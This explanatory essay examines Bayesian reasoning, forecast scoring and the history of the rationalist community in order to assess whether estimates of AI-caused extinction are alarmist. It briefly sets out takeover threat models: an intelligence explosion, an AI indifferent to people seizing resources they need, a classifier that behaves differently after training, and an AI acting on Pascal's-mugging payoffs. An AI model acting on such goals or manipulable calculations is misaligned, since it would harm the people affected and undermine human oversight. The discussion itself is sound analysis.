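# Bayesian rationalism, existential risk and the charge of alarmism about AI

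## Bayesian probability, existential risk and what a charge of alarmism claims

Bayesian rationalism is the view that people should hold their beliefs as probabilities and use Bayes' theorem to revise them as evidence comes in. The rationalist community, the people and organisations that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, tries to reason this way. Many of its members have concluded that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and they assign probabilities to that outcome. Critics say the probabilities, or the way people talk about and act on them, are alarmist. Assessing that charge requires some probability theory and attention to which disaster each number refers to.

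### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse at 7-to-5 to win has a 7/12 chance of winning. In this form the theorem is one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that, for a medical test, this ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate.

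Suppose 1% of a group have a disease. A test detects it in 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 9% of the people who don't. Someone from the group tests positive. The prior odds were 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 90/9, or 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A guess near 90% would be too high because it ignores how rare the disease is. A second positive result, from an independent test with the same error rates, multiplies the odds by 10 again and raises the probability to about 50%.

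Now suppose a doctor had reason to start this patient at 10% instead of 1%. The same test raises the doctor's estimate to about 53%. A colleague who started at 1% can agree completely about how strong the test is as evidence, and the two will still reach very different estimates because they started with different priors.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The 1% in that example is a frequency, found by counting patients. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the records could repeat his calculation. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts Graunt's figure with p(doom), a person's own probability that AI will cause extinction or some comparable disaster. P(doom) isn't a frequency, because there are no past human extinctions to count.

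Defining probability as observed frequency goes wrong for any event that happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that a coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias. Next year's election will also happen only once, yet people still talk sensibly about who is likely to win. Bayesians avoid the problem by treating a probability as a degree of belief, or subjective probability, which need not rest on a count.

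One way to measure a degree of belief is by betting. Under the definition in the textbook chapter *Probabilism*, your degree of belief in rain is 0.8 if you would pay at most 80p for a ticket that is worth £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Degrees of belief also have to be consistent with each other. Someone who pays 60p for a £1 ticket on rain and another 60p for a £1 ticket on no rain spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. A person is safe from Dutch books if and only if their betting prices obey the rules of probability.

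That is a weak requirement, because somebody could be 99.9% sure of an absurdity and keep all her other beliefs consistent with it. Evidence normally corrects such people. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* explains that two people who start far apart tend towards the same probability if they keep updating on the same data, such as repeated throws of a die. Extinction can't be observed repeatedly, so people can update only on indirect evidence, and a difference in priors can last for decades.

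The philosopher Nick Bostrom put subjective probability at the centre of the study of extinction. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) still counts the test as a real risk, because people had to decide using what they knew at the time. He also saw that the betting definition fails for extinction, and remarked in a footnote that only a fool would bet on it, since the winner could never collect. People still dispute whether a degree of belief about AI and extinction means anything, and the dispute intensified in September 2026.

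### Expected value

Bayesians get from probabilities to a decision by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A homeowner might face an even chance this year of a £100 plumbing repair and a 1-in-500 chance of a fire that would do £200,000 of damage. The expected loss is £50 from the plumbing and £400 from the fire, so the fire is the bigger problem by a factor of eight, even though it almost certainly won't happen.

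Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If a traveller cannot tell whether it does, and the expected harm of going in exceeds the expected benefit, staying out is the right decision even if the cave turns out to be empty. He also argues, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify, though that difficulty does not make the risk large either.

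### How to score a forecast, and why extinction resists it

A single forecast of 80% is hard to call right or wrong, but a series of them can be checked against events. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Forecasting skill involves more than calibration. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

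The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts by averaging the squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance on Monday, when it rains, and a 20% chance on Tuesday, when it stays dry, scores 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.2² = 0.04, an average of 0.065. Forecasting 50% on both days would have scored 0.25.

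The psychologist Philip Tetlock built a research programme on scoring of this sort. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes Tetlock's remedy for vague experts, which was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. No forecaster would be left to be scored if all humans died, and Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" for that forecast.

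If extinction doesn't happen, the Brier score does little to show whose forecast was better. Suppose Ann puts the probability of extinction this decade at 10% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, Ann scores 0.01 and Ben scores 0.000001, both very good. Survival was 90% likely on Ann's view and 99.9% likely on Ben's, so the likelihood ratio in Ben's favour is only 1.11. If they repeated their forecasts every decade, it would take about 22 decades of survival to reach a ratio of 10, which the medical test gave with a single result.

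One substitute researchers have proposed is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters with good records try to predict the median forecast of another team of such forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Forecasters get feedback within days, but the method directly measures skill at predicting people, which they consider an imperfect proxy for skill at predicting the world. A 2022 tournament used the method on superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and on specialists. The superforecasters scored better, but Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, points out that their edge came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

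Another approach is to forecast smaller disasters, because survivors can check whether the forecasts were right. Harford describes a project of Tetlock's in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones is difficult. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tried it with terrorism, where the data are unusually good. They cover more than 13,000 attacks over about 50 years, and the death tolls follow a clear statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate very seriously, because the curve fits over three orders of magnitude and would have to hold for another seven.

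### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Much of the apparent disagreement about AI comes from people assigning probabilities to different events. Human extinction is the narrowest of these, and in the 2022 tournament it meant any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, though the tournament required more than 10% of people to die within five years.

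Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2013 paper makes extinction one of four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows why defining the catastrophe simply as extinction doesn't work. The heat death of the universe makes extinction certain eventually, so the catastrophe has to be extinction that comes early.

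A global catastrophe is not existential if humanity recovers, as it did from the Black Death, which may have killed about a tenth of the people then alive. On Bostrom's account, a stable world regime that blocked technological progress forever would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

The table sets out some published probabilities for AI-caused disaster with the event and the deadline attached.

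| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic | All humans killed | Within a decade of September 2026 | More than 10% | Harford |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | Hadshar |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament (median) | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | 12% | Hadshar |
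| AI experts, 2022 tournament (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament (median) | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| AI forecasting systems | Roughly a billion deaths | 2030 | Less than 0.5% | Harford |

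The experts' estimates are about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction, which are large gaps. Comparing the experts' 12% for catastrophe with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction gives a factor of more than 30, but most of that difference comes from comparing two different events.

Different deadlines make estimates just as hard to compare. Hubinger and Ord both give figures near 10%, but they are far from agreeing, because Hubinger's is the chance of everyone dying within ten years, while Ord's covers a broader range of outcomes over a century. A 10% chance per decade, if it stayed constant for nine decades, would compound to about 61%, though Hubinger may well not think the risk stays constant.

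### Three charges in one word

A charge of alarmism about AI can mean that a person's risk estimates are too high, that the estimates have no basis, or that their speech and actions are out of proportion. A person can be guilty of one of these without the others, and each would take different evidence to settle.

The complaint that the estimates are too high presupposes that some lower number would be better. Another year of human survival is almost no evidence of that, for the reason Ann and Ben illustrate. The worried forecasters' record on nearer events would be better evidence. If the AI developments and accidents they call 50% likely consistently happen only 10% of the time, the charge gains a lot of support. If those events happen about as often as forecast, and people who dismissed the danger had thought them improbable, it loses support. Evidence of a systematic bias would also count.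 titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, wanting to sound humble, gives a 5% chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific figure is around 1 in 14,000, so his estimate is about 700 times too high.

The charge that the numbers have no basis is more fundamental. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past cases involving similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction by AI has no such class. In at least one group, estimates also changed with irrelevant details, which supports their argument. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When it gave people from the same sample examples of rare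 events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The respondents were members of the public who had not studied the question, and the result doesn't show which format misled them.

An estimate has some basis if it holds up when the question is reworded and follows from premises that others can dispute one at a time. It has more if informed people who start far apart move closer as they argue. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2022 tournament, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially shifted the other side, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Some estimators claim little precision. Ord, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*,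 asks readers to take from his figures only "the right order of magnitude". Critics who argue that no estimate has a basis can't go on to say that the true risk is tiny, because that estimate would have no basis either.

Whether people are reacting disproportionately depends on what they say and do in response to an estimate, whether or not the estimate is sound. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and announces that everyone is going to die is exaggerating by her own estimate. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* describes people with a high p(doom) who argue that there is no point in having children or planning much for the future. That may follow if their estimate is 90%, but at 10% they are ignoring the far likelier case in which the children grow up. A low estimate doesn't make concern excessive. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38%, but they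 still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

The test is whether a precaution costs more than the loss it prevents. If a £100 sprinkler system halves the homeowner's £400 expected loss from fire, it is a bargain, and recommending it is not alarmist. If it costs £1,000 a year, the recommendation is out of proportion, even though the salesman described the fire risk accurately.

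## How the rationalist community came to focus on AI

The fear of intelligent machines is older than the rationalist community, which took it up in the form that I. J. Good, a Bayesian statistician, had given it. During the Second World War, Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers used Bayes' theorem to work out which settings of the German Enigma machine were improbable. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that Good, an atheist, eventually raised his probability for the existence of God from zero to 0.1. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

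### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 text by Good, who set it out in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

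"Unquestionably" is too strong, because an explosion requires the improvements to compound. If each generation of machines is 10% better at design but the next 10% is twice as hard to find, progress slows.

Good also judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine he described within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Nobody did, but one miss at odds only slightly better than even is weak evidence against a forecaster.

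Good began the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. Barrat connects this to the Cold War, when Good thought people needed better thinking than their own to get out of trouble. By 1970 he was worried enough about the dangers to propose an association for dealing with them (Good 1970, abstract). In a 1998 biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

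### An institute founded to build AI sooner

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge relayed Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. The idea appealed to transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. They argued about it on mailing lists in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on one of these, the Extropy list. In July 2000 they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

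The Institute's first aim was to build superhuman AI, and much of the motive was concern about a different existential risk, nanotechnology. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about 20. Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, machines that assemble things atom by atom, "no later than 2010". He thought it virtually certain that someone would misuse it, and that it could destroy the planet. He believed only a superintelligence could manage such a weapon, so the safest course was to build one first.

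In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described design features meant to make an AI benevolent. But he later recalled seeing this as something to do "just to be sure", because he didn't really believe a superintelligence could go badly wrong.

Yudkowsky changed his mind around 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says this happened while he was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes. The effect was neither a mind nor evolution, but like both it narrowed the range of possible futures. He began to think of intelligence in the same way, as a process that steers towards whatever its goal specifies and has no built-in means of recognising and correcting a stupid goal. He concluded that an AI design he had proposed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with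 no programs to run.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes what he did next, which was to stop. He admitted that he had gone six years without updating, and decided that he should not have proceeded until he knew the ground was safe. (He wrote both accounts from memory and warned that he wasn't sure what year things had happened.)

He reversed his view because he noticed a consequence of things he already believed. That is a legitimate reason to change a probability, but it gave other people only an argument to assess, with no new experiment or accident to examine. The AI researcher Shane Legg disagreed with the new plan in the comments. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would miss important things, and would probably also finish after somebody else had built the first powerful AI. Two years later he co-founded the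 AI company DeepMind.

### How the method led to AI

Bostrom's 2002 paper came out of the same small community. He thanked Atkins and the economist Robin Hanson for comments, and he had presented an earlier version at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He already expected AI to arrive fairly soon, having made the case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

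Bostrom's 2002 paper, one of the founding texts on existential risk, ranks sudden causes of extinction roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He recommended developing superintelligence early, because it could help with the other dangers, including nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

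Bostrom also wrote in the paper that, in his subjective opinion, it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He described a direct way of reaching such a figure, which is to give each possible disaster a probability and add them up, and indirect constraints, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which could mean that most civilisations die out early. But he never showed a calculation that produced 25%, and he attached no deadline to it. Critics have no individual premises to dispute, so the estimate is open to the charge that it has no basis. Bostrom's practical conclusion didn't depend on the estimate, because he thought so much was at stake that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1%. In 2013 he calculated the lives involved.

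Bayesians estimate probabilities even for unprecedented events because the alternative is usually to treat the probability as zero without saying so. That habit led rationalists to consider the risk from AI, and a second habit, weighing disasters in proportion to the lives lost, led them to give it higher priority. In a well-known study, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this insensitivity to numbers scope neglect. Yudkowsky discussed it in one of his two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Bostrom co-edited. He observed that people who would never dream of hurting a child will respond to a threat to the whole species by saying that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. If a death counts the same however many others die with it, extinction outweighs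 any disaster that leaves most people alive. But this reasoning multiplies the lives at stake by the probability of losing them, so someone whose probability is ten times too high will think the problem ten times as important as it is.

Yudkowsky's other chapter in the book is about AI. It includes the story of a neural network that was supposed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the training photographs with tanks and those without were taken in different weather. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal. He used it to illustrate how a system can do what its builders want during training and something else afterwards. The Singularity Institute took the same view. In material from after his change of mind, it dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction. The danger it described was that an AI indifferent to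 people could have a use for the resources they need to stay alive.

Arguments like that sound silly to many people, but the rationalists deliberately didn't let this deter them. Good had written in 1965 that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Bostrom went further. The third item on his list of extinction risks, one place above badly programmed superintelligence, is the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. He thought it would be dishonest to leave this out unless someone refuted the argument for it. A willingness to look foolish is useful when a strange idea is true, and it let these writers discuss AI risk decades before most academics would. But they needed some other way to filter out strange ideas that are false.

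### From a blog to funders and AI companies

In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson. Over about three years he wrote several hundred essays, known as the Sequences, on probability, cognitive bias, physics, ethics and AI, and in 2009 he launched LessWrong to host the essays and give their readers a place to gather. Many readers came to learn about Bayes' theorem. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* credits one of the essays with helping him understand the theorem, or giving him the illusion that he did. Such a reader could have spent months learning to trust Yudkowsky's reasoning before reaching his case about AI.

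Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, took shape around 2010 and shared many of the rationalists' habits. Its members already compared charities by lives saved per dollar, so they had little difficulty with an argument about very large numbers of lives. The movement also drew these ideas from sources other than Yudkowsky. Garfinkel says he learned about Bayesian epistemology, expected utility and the psychology of bias from university courses and general reading before he engaged with either community.

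AI risk was not an automatic choice for effective altruists, either. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, was publicly dismissive of it at first, then changed his mind and wrote an analysis of why he had been slow. Other donors followed, among them Sam Bankman-Fried, whom The Point's *Dispatches from the present* counts as one of the most generous funders of AI-risk research until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. (Critics who lump these movements together under the acronym TESCREAL regard the shared ancestry as a reason for suspicion in itself.)

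The concern reached the AI companies through personal contact as much as through books. Legg had argued with Yudkowsky before DeepMind was founded. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record from October 2013 of a debate about strategy between Yudkowsky and others, including Dario Amodei, who didn't work in technology at the time. By 2017 Amodei was one of two people on OpenAI's safety team, and he went on to lead Anthropic. Yudkowsky's institute had given up on building AI because it considered the work too dangerous, but it had helped persuade some of the people who later built AI to take the danger seriously.

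### Why agreement inside the group is weak evidence

In 2013, Bostrom reported that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". This apparent expert consensus is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people don't examine an issue for years unless its opening arguments impress them.

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length a blog post in which the economist Philip Trammell explained how this can mislead. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true. How compelling each person finds the arguments depends on their real strength plus some random error. Those who find them weak leave, and the rest stay for a second round. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the case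 in depth believe it, and this can happen even if most of a random group would reject it after hearing the whole case.

Suppose a bad argument persuades 5% of its readers and a good one persuades 20%. A thousand people read one of these arguments. Those it persuades form a community, and the rest do not join.

| | If the argument is bad | If the argument is good |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who are persuaded and stay | 50 | 200 |
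| Agreement among those who stay | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement among all readers | 5% | 20% |

A visitor to the community finds that everyone agrees. This was certain whether the argument was good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the visitor should not update. The visitor would learn more by asking a reader picked at random from the original thousand. If that reader found the argument persuasive, the likelihood ratio would be 20/5, or 4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 80%. If not, the ratio would be 80/95, or about 0.84, which would lower it from 50% to about 46%.

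If randomly chosen readers judge an argument independently, their judgments quickly add up to strong evidence. Twenty converts out of a hundred would favour the argument being good by about a million to one, while five would favour it being bad by about 12,000 to one. The size of the community alone can't show whether the argument is good, because 200 believers could have come from 1,000 readers or from 4,000.

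A long argument can also lose most of its readers even when most people who consider each step accept it. Imagine a case with five steps, each of which satisfies 80% of the people who reach it. Of 1,000 readers, 200 leave at the first step, 160 at the second, and so on until about 328 accept the conclusion and two-thirds have rejected the case. Yet four-fifths of the people who considered each step accepted it, so believers can truthfully say that most people find each objection they hear unconvincing. Noosphere89 also relays a worse possibility from a commenter called 1a3orn. An especially bad early step may drive away the careful people who would have found the mistakes in later steps, much as an implausible opening email saves a scammer from wasting time on sceptical people.

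None of this makes the conclusion false. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and supporters of a true but difficult theory pass through the same filter. A large stock of arguments on one side doesn't prove that a filter produced it, since a correct conclusion would also attract good arguments. The filter also applies to skeptics. Someone who dismissed the idea after one article, and whose friends all did the same, learns no more from their agreement than believers learn from theirs.

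People are also more stubborn than the model allows. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, recalls in *Will AI end everything?* that on her first day in America, in 2008, her host told her to drop what she was doing and work on the problem. The argument did not persuade her, but she kept thinking about it for years. Some well-informed critics also kept engaging with the argument without ever accepting it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had still not found a clear logical argument for the Institute's position. A LessWrong member called Raemon, replying to Trammell's argument, said he had spent about four years reading the critics, including Hanson, and had become more worried because they seemed to him to miss the main points. His account is better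 evidence than a head count, but he is one of the people who stayed, and given the filter, we would expect the objections to look weak to him.

Nobody knows how many people properly heard the case for AI risk and rejected it. The 2022 forecasting tournament came closest to providing that number, because the unconvinced superforecasters stayed to hear the arguments. They weren't a random sample of humanity, but nobody had picked them for agreeing about AI, and their resistance counts somewhat against the higher estimates of the risk. Surveys of AI researchers are another way to reach people who weren't selected for already being persuaded.

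### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

If agreement within the group is weak evidence, a newcomer might instead defer to the person who has thought about the problem longest. Garfinkel wrote his 2022 review to discourage such deference to Yudkowsky, who had recently published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certainly doomed and that people could at best "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought the essay was frightening readers who did not know how Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts had turned out.

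Two of those forecasts had plainly failed. Nanotechnology had neither arrived nor destroyed anyone by 2010. In 2001 the Institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", and was designing a programming language called Flare for the purpose.

Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how fast AI would take off, in exchanges collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, a small team in a basement has a few deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel judges that the following decade fitted Hanson's view better,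 since progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. He also says that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support his roughly 50% credence in doom at the time.

Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these cases and that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. The review therefore can't measure Yudkowsky's calibration, because it selects his worst forecasts. The examples do show that he has been confidently wrong about a technology he expected to end the world, which is more relevant to his views on AI than an ordinary mistake would be.

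Defenders replied that the clearest failures date from when Yudkowsky was about 20, and that citing them was like holding an old high-school essay against him. Yudkowsky has asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and the 2001 timetable included the caveat that it was "only a guess". In later reflections under the review, Garfinkel rejected the comparison because most teenagers with bad opinions about nuclear power don't found an organisation and devote years of their lives to those opinions. He conceded that one of his examples, on the mathematics of rational choice, might not survive scrutiny, and that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky.

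A commenter gave a stronger reply, calling a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone doing original work. The commenter argued that only people who avoid large claims can avoid large mistakes, and that effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but answered that originality is a reason to read someone's arguments and a poor reason to adopt his probabilities. He added that by 2022 the question in dispute was whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. Garfinkel's answer seems right. The shift among effective altruists is also weaker support for Yudkowsky than the commenter supposed, because a movement's views can change as people join and leave.

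The nanotechnology episode is relevant to the third charge of alarmism, about disproportionate action, as well as to accuracy. It shows that overestimating a risk is not always the safer mistake. Yudkowsky's inflated fear of nanotechnology gave him a reason to rush AI, and by his own later account, the AI he had proposed would have killed everyone if it had worked.

### Converts from outside

Better evidence would come from people who weren't selected for their views on AI risk and who had reasons to resist the idea that AI is dangerous. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn the public that AI might destroy humanity, and he put the chance at between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year and said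 he regretted his life's work. LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Alexander cites the three to rebut the claim that AI companies invented the danger for profit, but they are also useful here because the prize committee chose them without considering their views on extinction.

Two out of three is a high rate of persuasion, and with the illustrative figures of 5% and 20%, it would give a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of the argument being good. The real ratio is probably lower. Nobody knows how often a bad argument would persuade a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues who have known each other for decades don't make up their minds independently. Three people is also a very small sample, and Alexander knew how they had divided before he chose them as an example.

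Still, Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers building the technology and had no obvious interest in concluding that it was dangerous. They spoke out when AI systems were improving quickly, so what they saw the systems do may have influenced them more than anything on LessWrong. If so, their alarm rests partly on observation, unlike Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002. Good's reversal in 1998 was independent in another way, since it predated the Singularity Institute by two years.

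These conversions make it hard to dismiss the concern as the product of one insular community, but they give much less support to the community's highest estimates of the risk. Even the top of Hinton's range leaves humanity an even chance of survival, while Yudkowsky by then thought it had almost none.

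## Pascal's mugging and the argument from enormous stakes

Someone who doubts the rationalists' highest estimates may still give extinction priority, because expected value depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Nick Bostrom put numbers on this in 2013. In a scenario he called conservative, humanity never leaves Earth and keeps a population of one billion for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation:

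10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

Some donors took the argument further. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator and later Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had met numerous people who thought charities working against extinction must be the best ones to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. If that is right, a donor has little reason to ask whether such a charity does its work well.

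### The mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, since an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite cost, however unlikely God may be. One reply is that many gods are possible, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) built a version with finite numbers, which don't cancel so easily.

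A stranger demands five dollars. He says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

The stranger's story is almost certainly false, but a Bayesian can't give it a probability of zero. One formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's prior for every bit of information needed to describe it. If the story took 10,000 bits, its prior would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰. Dividing 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10³⁰¹⁰ makes almost no difference to it. The stranger can also add another arrow, which raises the stakes much more than it complicates his story.

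Readers objected that the mugger might just as well kill the people because he got the money. This objection works only if the killings are exactly as likely whether or not he is paid. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance, and even a minute difference in probability is decisive once it is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than hand over the five dollars, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He also worried about AI, because a person would laugh the stranger off but an AI built to multiply probabilities by payoffs would act on the result. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retold the problem as a dialogue in which the mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite" and leaves with Pascal's wallet. Two of the leading advocates of work on existential risk thus also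 publicised the best-known reason to distrust multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous payoffs.

The stranger in Pascal's mugging offers no evidence. He only names a large number, and he could just as easily have named a larger one. If people act on a warning about extinction only because the claimed stakes are so large, the charge of alarmism is fair.

### Ways to refuse, and what they cost

Robin Hanson replied two days later, proposing a lower prior probability for claims of unusual influence. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should assign a prior of about 1/N to really being in it. The expected stakes are then N lives times 1/N, or about one life, whatever number the stranger picks.

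Evidence still counts under this rule, but its effect is odd. Suppose the stranger produces a sign that is a million times more probable if his story is true. The expected stakes rise to about a million lives, and would be the same had he threatened 3↑↑↑3 people instead of 3↑↑↑↑3. His victim would have to act as if a million lives were at stake while remaining practically certain that none were. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky describes a badly dressed stranger who offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Even after seeing this, someone whose prior was below one in a googolplex would have to keep treating the offer as bogus.

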